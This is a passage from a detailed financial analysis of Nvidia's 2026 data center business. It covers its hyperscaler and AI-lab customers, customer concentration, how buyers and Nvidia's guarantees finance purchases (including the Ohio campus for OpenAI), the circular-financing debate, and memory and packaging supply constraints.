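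Amazon has made the largest commitment Nvidia has described for a single hyperscaler. Kress said in August that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was deploying another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. AWS will also take Vera processors, some inside Rubin systems and some on their own.

She did not disclose the deal's price or its mix of GPU generations. At $50,000 per GPU package, the average that Huang's October 2025 figures implied for Blackwell, 2 million packages would cost $100 billion. At about $114,000, which Nvidia's figures for the Portsmouth campus imply for Vera Rubin, they would cost almost $230 billion. Either total would halve if AWS counts each package as two GPUs, as Huang did in October. About 17 of the 24 months fall within the forecast period, so if deliveries are even, Amazon's order would account for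 roughly $70 billion to $160 billion of the $1 trillion.

Kress said every major hyperscaler had ordered Vera Rubin by August. When Nvidia published its November results, the first racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, and at the AI clouds CoreWeave and Nebius, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Nvidia did not say how many racks it had shipped. Several hyperscalers also design their own AI chips, which could let them buy less from Nvidia later.

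### AI clouds, companies and governments

AI clouds appear to make up most of ACIE. At Nvidia's rate for Blackwell, the 5 gigawatts that Kress expected them to add in 2026 would bring Nvidia about $125 billion. ACIE brought in $120 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, and would reach about $168 billion for the year if the last quarter only matched the third. AI clouds would then account for about 75% of ACIE's revenue. This is a rough estimate, since some of the machines they installed in 2026 were probably bought in 2025.

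Huang said that ACIE customers want a complete data center system, not individual chips, and do not buy custom chips. They are attractive to Nvidia because it can sell them processors, networking and software together. AI clouds serve businesses, startups and governments, as well as hyperscalers that cannot build fast enough, so part of ACIE's revenue also depends on the hyperscalers. A hyperscaler could probably give up rented machines more easily than its own once the contracts end.

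Companies that run Nvidia's systems on their own premises form a much smaller market. Kress said the automotive industry spent $8 billion on such systems in the 12 months to July 2026, and financial services, manufacturing and health care together spent $7 billion. The total of $15 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue in that period. Trading firms such as Jane Street use the systems to develop trading strategies, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb is investing in a Vera Rubin system. Many other businesses use Nvidia's chips only through a cloud, so the $15 billion understates businesses' total use of the chips.

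Governments usually buy through a local AI cloud. Kress argued that a country will give land and electricity to a domestic company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". Her examples included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta and Neysa in India, and YTL in Malaysia. Nvidia's sovereign business more than tripled in the year to July 2026 and grew 35% in the final three months of that period, but Kress did not give its size. The largest known commitment is Saudi Arabia's agreement for at least 400,000 GPUs. Japan's national AI company, Noetra, plans to build a data center with Nvidia for training open models.

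### Direct buyers and final users

Nvidia uses the term "indirect customer" for a company that buys its products through one of its direct customers. Cloud companies and AI labs can be both direct and indirect customers. A large cloud company, for example, might order some racks from Nvidia and others from a Taiwanese manufacturer.

A company that only rents the machines from someone else is neither a direct nor an indirect customer of Nvidia. If CoreWeave orders servers from a manufacturer and rents them out to an AI lab, the manufacturer is Nvidia's direct customer and CoreWeave is the indirect one, even though the lab's demand is the reason for the order.

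Nvidia's revenue by region shows that its products can be bought in one place and used in another. In the July quarter, direct customers based in China and Hong Kong spent $7.9 billion. Yet the Hopper chips Nvidia shipped to customers in China under US licenses brought in less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Some of the other buyers presumably make servers or graphics cards for use elsewhere.

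The mix of direct buyers can also change quickly while the final users stay the same. Nvidia's revenue from direct customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the April 2026 quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter. Revenue from direct customers in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, even as Nvidia's total sales rose 18%. American cloud companies may have ordered more through Taiwanese manufacturers, but Nvidia does not say so in its filing.

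### The AI labs behind the orders

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, rely partly on machines that other companies bought. OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity running on Nvidia systems. Meta buys many systems itself, but CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had also agreed to pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Machines that CoreWeave buys for Meta would fall under ACIE, even though Meta is a hyperscaler.

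If, for example, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave each bought $10 billion of systems and rented them all to OpenAI, Nvidia would have $30 billion of sales to three customers in different lines of business. If OpenAI then halved its plans, all three would have a reason to cut their next orders, and Nvidia could lose $15 billion in sales.

The table lists the largest commitments for which Nvidia has given an amount, including those by users who may not buy the machines themselves. The values for OpenAI, Anthropic and the unnamed lab use Nvidia's August rates per gigawatt for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

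| Buyer or user | Amount | Period | Approximate value to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 12 gigawatts, existing and planned | Through 2030 | $300 billion to $480 billion |
| Amazon | 2 million GPUs | August 2026 to July 2028 | $100 billion to $230 billion |
| An AI lab that Kress did not name | Nearly 2 gigawatts | Not stated | $50 billion to $80 billion |
| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt | Not stated | $25 billion to $40 billion |
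| Saudi Arabia | 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs | Three years | $10 billion to $30 billion |

Adding the rows would overstate demand, because any of Amazon's 2 million GPUs that OpenAI rents would be counted twice. The unnamed lab's 2 gigawatts include only the capacity for which Nvidia will help with credit. Kress said the lab had also secured "substantial" capacity without that help. Converge Digest's *nvidia ai infrastructure buildout accelerates* lists Anthropic's gigawatt as a mix of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

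OpenAI's 12 gigawatts equal about a third of the 34 gigawatts that the $1 trillion forecast probably implies, but much of OpenAI's total will come too late to count toward the forecast. For example, 4.25 gigawatts are for nine data centers at the Portsmouth campus that should begin opening in fiscal 2029, which starts around the end of January 2028. Nvidia may ship some of the equipment shortly before then, but most of those sales should fall outside the forecast period.

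OpenAI does not own that site either. SB Energy, the developer, will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, and Nvidia will guarantee part of the payments.

### How concentrated Nvidia's sales are

Nvidia discloses how much of its total revenue comes from each direct customer that accounts for at least 10%, but doesn't name the customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* puts the largest at 22% in fiscal 2026, or about $47 billion. The two largest together made up 36% that year, according to TMTPost's *英伟达客户集中度持续上升，前三大客户收入占比达44%* (2026). No customer reached 10% in fiscal 2023.

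| Period | Shares of the largest direct customers | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 22% and 14% | 36% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | 20% and 15% | 35% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 16%, 15% and 13% | 44% |
| Quarter ended July 2025 | 23% and 16% | 39% |
| Quarter ended July 2026 | 16% | 16% |

TMTPost presented the 44% as a further rise in concentration. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* also describes sales as increasingly dependent on a handful of customers, some of which may cut back. Concentration has clearly risen since fiscal 2023, but the 44% covers three customers, while the fiscal 2026 figure it is compared with covers two. The two largest customers accounted for 31% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, down from 35% a year earlier.

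The quarterly figures are too erratic to show a trend. Three customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, but only one did so in the July quarter. At least two of them must have fallen from about 15% or more in the April quarter to less than 10% in the July quarter. Two of the world's largest users of AI chips are unlikely to have lost interest within three months, so they may have received large deliveries in the spring or begun ordering through a server maker.

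Five direct customers owed Nvidia about $44 billion in July 2026, or 70% of the money due to it, up from about $22 billion, or 56%, in January. The share rose partly because Nvidia gave some large, creditworthy buyers longer to pay, so the change reflects payment terms more than which customers wanted the machines.

None of these shares measures how much Nvidia depends on final users. A server maker with 16% of Nvidia's revenue may build for several hyperscalers, in which case that revenue is safer than it looks. Conversely, a lab that rents from five cloud providers could indirectly account for 20% of Nvidia's sales and not appear in the disclosure.

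### How far variety protects Nvidia

Nvidia uses the split between hyperscalers and other customers to argue that its growth does not depend on a few companies. Kress said in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up "roughly half" of its data center business. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, concluded that the company's fortunes were not tied only to "four or five Big Tech capex budgets".

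The argument holds for problems that affect one buyer or one type of buyer. AI clouds and governments could buy the Nvidia systems that Amazon no longer wanted if it moved more of its work to its own chips. If one lab lost users to another, Nvidia could sell to the lab that gained them. Governments also have political reasons to continue national projects when private companies cut back, though these projects often depend on small local clouds.

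Having a variety of customers protects Nvidia less against a problem that affects the labs as a group, such as investors becoming unwilling to fund them, because hyperscalers and AI clouds would lose tenants at the same time. The customers outside Hyperscale are also financially weaker. Nvidia warned in its August filing that AI clouds and AI labs currently cannot secure the long-term contracts and cheap financing they need, and that this could slow its growth.

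Kress expected the labs that need support from Nvidia's balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business "next year", apparently fiscal 2028. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 would be about $424 billion, counting its guidance for the final quarter. If revenue then grew 70%, as Nvidia forecast in August, it would reach about $720 billion in fiscal 2028, and the labs' quarter would be about $180 billion.

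If the labs withdrew, other customers could replace part of their $180 billion. Nvidia's revenue would double to about $847 billion if it could meet all the demand it expected in fiscal 2028. The unmet demand of $127 billion would cover about 70% of the labs' amount. But some of that demand must come from the labs, and some from clouds that plan to rent to them, so other customers would replace less than 70%.

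Even if Nvidia lost the whole $180 billion and replaced none of it, sales would be close to its original target, because by Rasgon's estimate the August guidance exceeded that target by about $200 billion. The larger danger is that the one-quarter figure understates how much of Nvidia's business depends on the labs. Kress said the rest of the machines would go to customers with strong credit or the backing of a company that has it. Microsoft would fit that description even when it buys systems to rent to OpenAI, so the labs' share is probably well above a quarter.

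## How the purchases are paid for

Hyperscalers pay for Nvidia's systems with cash from their own businesses and, increasingly, with borrowed money. AI clouds borrow against their customers' contracts, and the AI labs that rent from them depend heavily on investors. Nvidia also supports some of its buyers. In the nine months to October 25, 2026, its share purchases and credit to customers could have financed at most 37% of its data center sales, or about 50% if its promises to rent capacity are included. The actual figure was probably much lower. But much of this support would lose value in a downturn that also cut Nvidia's sales.

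### Hyperscalers' cash and borrowing

On Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call, Kress estimated hyperscalers' capital spending at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027. That spending also covers land, buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue was about $152 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be $212 billion, or about 27% of Kress's spending figure for 2026.

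Hyperscalers' capital spending plans are large enough to cover their share of the remaining sales in the $1 trillion forecast. After October 25, Nvidia had about $535 billion of the forecast left to sell. If hyperscalers bought 56% of that, their share in the latest quarter, they would pay Nvidia about $300 billion by the end of 2027. These purchases would take about 21% of their planned capital spending over those 14 months, which is roughly $1.4 trillion.

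It is less clear where the hyperscalers will get $1.3 trillion. Operating cash is what a company's business brings in after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. A company that spends more than that on data centers must draw on savings, borrow, or lease them from others who have raised the money. Hyperscalers were already borrowing more by March 2026.

The table shows how much outside money they might need in 2027. It assumes their operating cash exactly covered $800 billion of spending in 2026, which is generous, and they pay nothing to shareholders. The growth rates are also assumptions.

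| Growth in operating cash from 2026 to 2027 | Operating cash in 2027 | Left to borrow, lease or take from savings | Share of 2027 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $960 billion | $340 billion | 26% |
| 40% | $1.12 trillion | $180 billion | 14% |
| 62.5% | $1.3 trillion | None | None |

Hyperscalers will need to borrow even if their businesses do well, unless their operating cash grows as fast as their building plans. Lenders have more reason to trust hyperscalers than startups, because hyperscalers can repay loans from advertising, software or retail income if AI earns less than expected.

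In a lease, an investor buys the machines or the building and the user pays rent. The user needs less money at the start but takes on a fixed obligation much like a debt. In October 2026 SpaceX, which also has an AI business, obtained a commitment for a $40 billion lease of computing equipment, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In*. Apollo and Goldman Sachs led the deal. Such deals usually depend on the user having an investment-grade credit rating, which means that rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. SpaceX has that rating, though it is not one of Huang's five hyperscalers.

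Nvidia also gives some investment-grade customers with large projects between 90 days and a year to pay, according to its August filing. Its "days sales outstanding", which expresses the money customers owe as a number of days of sales, rose from 45 to 60 in a single quarter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By October 25 customers owed $81.0 billion, Cape Fear Advisors reported, which works out to about 64 days.

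If a customer takes delivery of $10 billion of systems and has a year to pay, Nvidia records the $10 billion at delivery. Nvidia pays 4.25% interest on notes it issued in June 2026, due in 2028. At that rate, waiting a year for the cash would cost Nvidia about $425 million, in effect giving the customer a discount of about 4% that isn't reflected in the price.

Nvidia's operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion in the April quarter to $24.1 billion in the July quarter, even though revenue rose 18%. Nvidia attributed the drop to taxes and to changes in working capital, which includes money customers owe and unsold inventory.

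Some customers instead pay before delivery. They advanced Nvidia $15.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier. By the end of July, Nvidia had recognized most of those advances as revenue and still held $2.8 billion of them. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at that point.

### AI clouds and AI labs

An AI cloud usually cannot pay for a data center out of its own income. It signs a contract to rent computing power to a customer for several years, then borrows against that contract, buys the machines, and repays the loan from the rent.

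Kress expected AI clouds to add 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $190 billion, including about $125 billion for Nvidia's products. Landlords pay part of that, because AI clouds often lease their buildings.

How much an AI cloud company can borrow depends heavily on who its customers are. CoreWeave's contract with Meta is good security for a loan because Meta has other income it can use to pay. A contract with an AI lab is riskier, since the lab may need to keep raising money to pay. Cape Fear Advisors wrote that CoreWeave used to rely on shareholders' money but now runs on its customers' cash and credit.

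AI clouds and AI labs have trouble borrowing cheaply. This is a serious weakness for the forecast, because customers other than hyperscalers make up 44% of Nvidia's data center business.

AI labs use money from customers and investors to rent computing capacity. Their revenue has grown quickly, but so have their costs, and venture capital funds have covered much of the shortfall.

Labs have also started to borrow. Anthropic has a new revolving credit line, which it can draw on, repay and draw on again. Cape Fear Advisors reported that the lenders hold claims on Anthropic's assets until two of the three major rating agencies rate the company investment grade. If the labs earn such ratings, they will be able to borrow more cheaply and will need less help from Nvidia.

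Nvidia is paid early in this chain. An AI cloud may pay it within weeks, then collect rent from a lab for five years. If the lab fails in the third year, the cloud, its shareholders and its lenders bear the loss first, and Nvidia loses only future orders. But when Nvidia supports its buyers, it takes on some of that loss.

### What Nvidia provides

Nvidia's August filing and the accompanying commentary describe several kinds of support. The October figures in the table come from Cape Fear Advisors.

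| Kind of support | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to buy shares in other companies | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Leases that have not begun, and cloud services | $74 billion | $102 billion |
| Money customers owe Nvidia | $63.1 billion | $81.0 billion |
| Guarantees, at their maximum | $108.5 billion | $118.0 billion |

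The rows measure different things, so their total would mean little. Customers will pay most of what they owe within months, while Nvidia may never pay anything under the guarantees. Much of the third row is for Nvidia's own research. Shilov put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November.

Nvidia held about $99 billion of shares in other companies at the end of July. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. About $31 billion went into private companies. Cape Fear Advisors reported another $15.4 billion of investments in the October quarter.

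Nvidia has promised to invest in AI labs, companies that finance data centers, and other private companies. A lab that sells its own shares to Nvidia can spend the cash on computing and does not have to repay it. The accounts do not show how much of that spending comes back to Nvidia.

In the July quarter, Nvidia began promising some AI clouds that buy its systems that it would rent capacity on them, typically for six years. If a cloud finds a customer willing to pay more, it can rent the capacity to that customer instead, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Nvidia may then receive a share of the cloud's revenue.

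Suppose an AI cloud buys $1 billion of systems, and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity that other customers don't take, up to $1.2 billion over six years. Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue when it delivers the systems. If other customers take three quarters of the capacity, Nvidia pays about $300 million for the rest. If they take none, Nvidia pays the full $1.2 billion, which is more than it received for the systems. Nvidia can use the capacity it rents for its own research, but it may not need that much.

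The cloud company gets most of the benefit if rents rise, and Nvidia takes most of the loss if they fall. Lenders value Nvidia's promise because it gives a young company a tenant with an excellent credit rating. None of the $36 billion Nvidia had promised by July falls due before fiscal 2028.

The agreements had become safer for Nvidia by October. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia's commitment now takes effect only after the cloud provider has secured its financing, installed the machines and had them accepted. Lenders must therefore bear the risk that a project is never finished.

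**Leases.** By July, Nvidia had signed $45 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun. It planned to use $25 billion of them mainly to design and test its products. It expected other companies to take over the other $20 billion, before or after those leases begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Nvidia can secure a building more easily than an AI cloud can, but if no one takes over the lease, Nvidia has to pay the rent for about fifteen years. In November, Cape Fear Advisors put the leases in Nvidia's own name at $74 billion.

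Nvidia has promised to pay part of some partners' rent if they default. Its guarantees for AI cloud companies' leases come to at most $3.5 billion, and those companies have set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss. The other $105 billion of the July total is for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. Nvidia included those guarantees in the July total even though it signed them in August.

The maximum Nvidia could owe under its AI financing guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion in the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The lack of payments is weak evidence about the risk in Ohio, because no lease there had begun.

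### The Ohio campus, step by step

At SB Energy's 4.25-gigawatt campus near Portsmouth, Ohio, the arrangement works as follows:

1. SB Energy secures the land and power and puts up the buildings. OpenAI does not have an investment-grade rating, so Nvidia's guarantees make its promise to pay rent more valuable to whoever finances the construction.
2. When a building is ready, OpenAI's 20-year lease on it begins, and OpenAI starts paying SB Energy. Nvidia's guarantee for that building takes effect at the same time.
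3. OpenAI, or a company that rents machines to it, buys Nvidia's systems to fill the building. The guarantees cover only part of the rent and power payments, so the buyer has to finance the systems separately.
4. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the systems, not when it signs a guarantee or when OpenAI pays rent.
5. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. A guarantee ends when the lease does, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. Cape Fear Advisors found that the published contract hides the rating required.

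In return, SB Energy will allow only Nvidia's AI systems on the campus, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At its current gross margin of 75%, it would keep about $113 billion to $150 billion of that after the cost of making the systems. One full generation would earn Nvidia more than the most it could have to pay under the guarantees. But if OpenAI failed early, Nvidia might have to pay before it had sold a full generation.

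Nvidia owes money only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, and Nvidia would pay the difference between that value and what SB Energy can recover from a new tenant or a sale, rather than take over the whole rent.

For example, suppose the guaranteed value of one building is $10 billion, and SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion. Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference, or $27 billion if the same shortfall occurred on all nine buildings. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia in full, but that promise might be worth very little if OpenAI were insolvent.

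The rating agency S&P made its own estimate of the gap between the guaranteed values and what the buildings are worth. Cape Fear Advisors reported that S&P adds $4.2 billion to its measure of Nvidia's debt in fiscal 2029, an amount that rises to about $37.7 billion in fiscal 2032. The second figure is 36% of the $105 billion maximum.

Both the example and S&P's estimate depend on what someone else would pay for the buildings. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, which is also when other tenants would be scarce. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts on the site, which would nearly double the campus.

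The guarantees matter less for the $1 trillion forecast than for Nvidia's sales after 2027.

### How much of its own sales Nvidia could have financed

Nvidia does not publish the share of its sales that depends on its own support, but its accounts make it possible to calculate an upper bound. The calculation covers the nine months to October 25, 2026, during which data center revenue was $271.9 billion. It combines Nvidia's filing for the first six months with Cape Fear Advisors' figures and Nvidia's reported revenue for the last three.

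| Support | Amount | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that Nvidia bought | $57.8 billion | 21% |
| Increase in money customers owe | $42.5 billion | 16% |
| Cash and credit together | $100.3 billion | 37% |
| Promises to rent capacity, at their July level | $36.0 billion | 13% |
| All support | $136.3 billion | 50% |

The 37% figure assumes that every company Nvidia invested in had spent all the money on Nvidia's data center products, directly or through a cloud, by October 25. It also assumes that the whole increase in what customers owe is credit they needed in order to buy.

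Neither is realistic, because Nvidia also invested in companies that are not large buyers of its systems, and labs spend much of their money on salaries and on rent due in later years. Sales growth alone would have increased the amount customers owed. If they had owed Nvidia the same proportion of its quarterly revenue as in January, the October balance would have been about $65.4 billion, so slower payment explains only $15.6 billion of the increase.

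The 50% figure also assumes that AI clouds borrowed a dollar for every dollar of rent Nvidia promised, and spent it all on Nvidia's systems by October. Nvidia had probably not delivered many of those systems by then, since its rent payments do not begin until fiscal 2028.

A more plausible estimate counts half of the share purchases and only the $15.6 billion from slower payment. That gives $44.5 billion, or 16% of data center revenue. The one-half share is a guess, because Nvidia does not publish what the companies did with the money.

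The calculation excludes the guarantees. The Ohio leases had not begun, and the older guarantees for AI clouds did not grow in the first half of the year. A rent guarantee does not itself pay for systems, though the $9.5 billion guarantee from the October quarter might have helped a buyer place an order.

These figures include only money and promises that came from Nvidia. The sales that depended on its support could be higher, because an investment by Nvidia may persuade other investors that a lab is a safe investment, and a promise to rent part of a data center may let an AI cloud borrow enough for all of it. If each dollar of the $44.5 billion brought in another dollar that buyers could not otherwise have raised, the share of sales that depended on Nvidia would double to about a third.

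Nvidia's support cannot explain the level of its sales, but in the most extreme case it could explain nearly all of the latest year's growth. Data center revenue rose 107% from $131.4 billion in the same three quarters of fiscal 2026. It would have risen 31% without the $100.3 billion of cash and credit, and only 3% without all $136.3 billion. In the more plausible case, it would still have risen 73%.

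### The circular financing dispute

Critics call these arrangements circular because money that leaves Nvidia as an investment can return as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab uses the money to rent computing power from an AI cloud, and the cloud spends $10 billion on Nvidia's systems. At a gross margin of 75%, those systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion and still owns $10 billion of shares in the lab.

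If the lab later fails and its shares become worthless, Nvidia will have paid out $12.5 billion and received $10 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion. But it will have reported the $7.5 billion profit first and the loss perhaps years later. In the meantime, investors who value Nvidia at about 20 times its annual profit, as they did in March, would have paid for that profit as though it would recur every year.

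Rising share prices can also make Nvidia's profit look larger. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the first half of fiscal 2027, about 17% of its profit before tax. Most of these gains were on paper. The shares are largely in companies whose value depends on the AI boom, which Nvidia's own investments help to sustain. Nvidia also publishes a profit figure that excludes these gains.

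The critics' strongest argument concerns a downturn. If investors stopped funding AI labs, Nvidia's orders would fall and its shares in the labs would lose value at the same time. AI clouds would ask Nvidia to rent the capacity they could not fill, and it would have to keep the leases it had planned to pass on and might later owe money in Ohio. Second-hand machines from failed companies would also compete with new ones, as gaming GPUs did in 2022.

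Something similar happened to telecommunications equipment makers around 2000. Companies such as Lucent, to which Raynovich compared Nvidia in March, lent new phone and internet companies money to buy equipment, and recorded the sales at once. When investors stopped funding the new companies, many failed, and the equipment makers lost the loans and the customers.

Nvidia is in a much stronger position to absorb such losses. It generated $69.9 billion in cash in the first half of fiscal 2027 after paying for its buildings and equipment, more than the $42.4 billion it spent on shares in other companies. S&P confirmed its AA credit rating in August. Nvidia also gives its longest payment terms to customers with good credit, whereas Lucent's borrowers were often startups. However, Nvidia paid its own shareholders another $45.3 billion in those six months through buybacks and dividends, and it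 borrowed $25 billion in June.

The comparison is therefore a better guide to Nvidia's future sales than to its chances of survival. Nvidia could survive losing the labs that need its support, but its revenue might fall sharply.

Kress replied to the critics that computing power, not demand, limits the labs. On this view, Nvidia is helping good customers through a temporary shortage of credit. A lab with more machines could serve more customers and pay its rent from the income, and it would eventually earn its own credit rating. On December 1, she said again that demand exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

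There is good evidence that customers want more computing than they can get, so the machines are unlike the telecommunications networks that stood largely unused after 2000. But this answers only part of the criticism, because a lab that spends $1.50 on computing to earn $1 from customers could sell everything it produced and still run out of money. The growth in tokens and the full use of Nvidia's machines don't show whether that is happening.

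The labs' own accounts could show whether they are becoming able to pay for their computing without outside money. The most important figure is the share of its computing bill that a lab covers with revenue from customers. If that share rises as the lab grows, Nvidia is supporting it only until it can pay for itself. If the share stays flat or falls, the lab will need ever more outside money, and Nvidia will have to provide some of it or lose sales. Training complicates the measure, because a lab could pay for today's services from its income and still need investors to fund the next model.

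Nvidia's promises to rent capacity shrink when AI clouds find other customers, so a fast decline would show that the demand exists without Nvidia. The total promised fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the October quarter. That is consistent with Kress's view, but the new conditions on the agreements may also have affected the total. A rise in Nvidia's payments for unwanted capacity from fiscal 2028 would support the critics.

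Nvidia's deals with outside lenders give some support to the critics' case. In August Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. Nvidia could choose to cover part of the loss if equipment or buildings turned out to be worth less than expected. Huang said this backing could be up to 25% of a deal, which would be about $125 billion if it applied to the whole $500 billion.

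According to Cape Fear Advisors, the New York Times reported on November 13 that none of these loans had closed and at least one of the six firms was discussing leaving. Later reports said that lenders wanted more protection than Nvidia was offering and that the first deal might not happen until January or later. Three months is a short time to arrange lending on this scale, so the delay alone does not show that the plan has failed.

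But four of the same six firms took part in the $40 billion lease for SpaceX, which relied mainly on SpaceX's own credit. They were evidently willing to finance AI computing when the borrower was strong. They seem to doubt whether Nvidia's weaker customers can repay them, even with Nvidia covering up to a quarter of the deal. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees".

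## Chips, packaging and memory: what limits production

Memory was the clearest shortage in Nvidia's supply chain in 2026. By October 25, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for memory, other parts and factory capacity, more than three times as much as six months earlier. The remaining systems in the $1 trillion forecast would cost about $150 billion to produce, so Nvidia seems to have ordered enough, but it would face large losses if customers cut back.

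### From wafer to rack

Work on a Vera Rubin NVL72 starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC builds each chip in layers on a wafer, a disk of silicon 30 centimeters across. A Rubin GPU contains two large dies, or pieces of silicon, each close to the largest size a chipmaking machine can print. About 60 dies fit on a wafer, so the 72 GPUs in one rack need about two and a half wafers even if every die works.

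SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the GPU and feeds it data. They stack thin memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, a rack holds about 20.7 terabytes of HBM. The rack's 36 Vera processors can take another 54 terabytes of low-power memory, the kind that phones use, so Nvidia competes for memory with phone makers as well as other AI chip designers. HBM also takes up roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to HBM produces less memory in total.

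Advanced packaging joins the GPU to its memory. TSMC places the GPU dies and eight stacks of HBM side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, then mounts that base on a larger one. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can ruin parts that have already passed their own tests. If ten parts each attach correctly 99% of the time, about one module in ten fails.

Contract manufacturers then fit the modules to circuit boards, add the liquid cooling, and build and test the rack. The table gives typical industry times because Nvidia does not publish its own for Vera Rubin.

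| Step | Main suppliers | Typical time | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 3 to 4 months | Short |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 6 months | Very short, with steep price rises |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and its subcontractors | 1 to 2 months | Tight, as in earlier years |
| Boards and cooling | Many, including Asia Vital Components for cooling | Weeks | Under strain, by Nvidia's account |
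| Assembly and testing | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Weeks | Under strain, by Nvidia's account |

TSMC and the memory makers work at the same time, so the whole process takes about eight or nine months, less than the sum of the rows. Huang announced in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production, and Nvidia began production shipments seven months later.

A rack with one part missing cannot ship, so more memory does not help if packaging capacity is full. When an analyst asked in August which shortage was worst, management answered that every part of the supply chain had to expand at once, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In May Huang expected Vera processors, which Nvidia designs itself, to stay in short supply for as long as the company sells Vera Rubin, according to Dolphin Research's *NVDA (Trans): Vera CPU alone could deliver $20bn in revenue this year* (2026).

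### The growth of supply commitments

Supply commitments are Nvidia's promises to buy goods and production capacity from its suppliers. They let a supplier build a new production line knowing it has a customer. They rose 63% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to the investment site Alpha Spread, and grew much faster in 2026.

| Date | Supply commitments | Increase in the quarter | Equal to how many quarters of production costs |
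|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $119 billion | | 5.8 |
| July 26, 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion (134%) | 11.6 |
| October 25, 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion (40%) | 13.4 |

The last column is calculated from Nvidia's production costs for the goods it sold in each quarter. The October commitments figure comes from secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing. Since commitments rose much faster than production costs, Nvidia must have been ordering further ahead, paying higher prices, or both.

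Some accounts give $145 billion for April instead of $119 billion. Dolphin Research describes the larger figure as supply commitments, including purchase obligations and prepayments. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) says it also includes inventory, the parts and products Nvidia already holds.

Financial News is right that the $145 billion measures total supply. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $119.0 billion of supply commitments and $25.8 billion of inventory, which add up to $144.8 billion. Comparing that total with July's $279 billion, which excludes inventory, would understate the increase. With inventory included, the July total was about $311 billion.

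Nvidia divided the July commitments by the year in which they fall due:

- $92 billion in the rest of fiscal 2027
- $87 billion in fiscal 2028
- $88 billion in fiscal 2029
- $12 billion in later years

About 64% of the total was therefore due within the forecast period, which ends around the close of fiscal 2028. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, but under the July schedule only about 4% of the money was due after fiscal 2029.

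### The $160 billion for memory

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported that in the July quarter Nvidia had committed to buy memory worth "up to $160 billion", including an agreement with SK Hynix. That figure equals the increase in all of Nvidia's supply commitments. Nvidia said the increase was "primarily" for memory but gave no separate amount.

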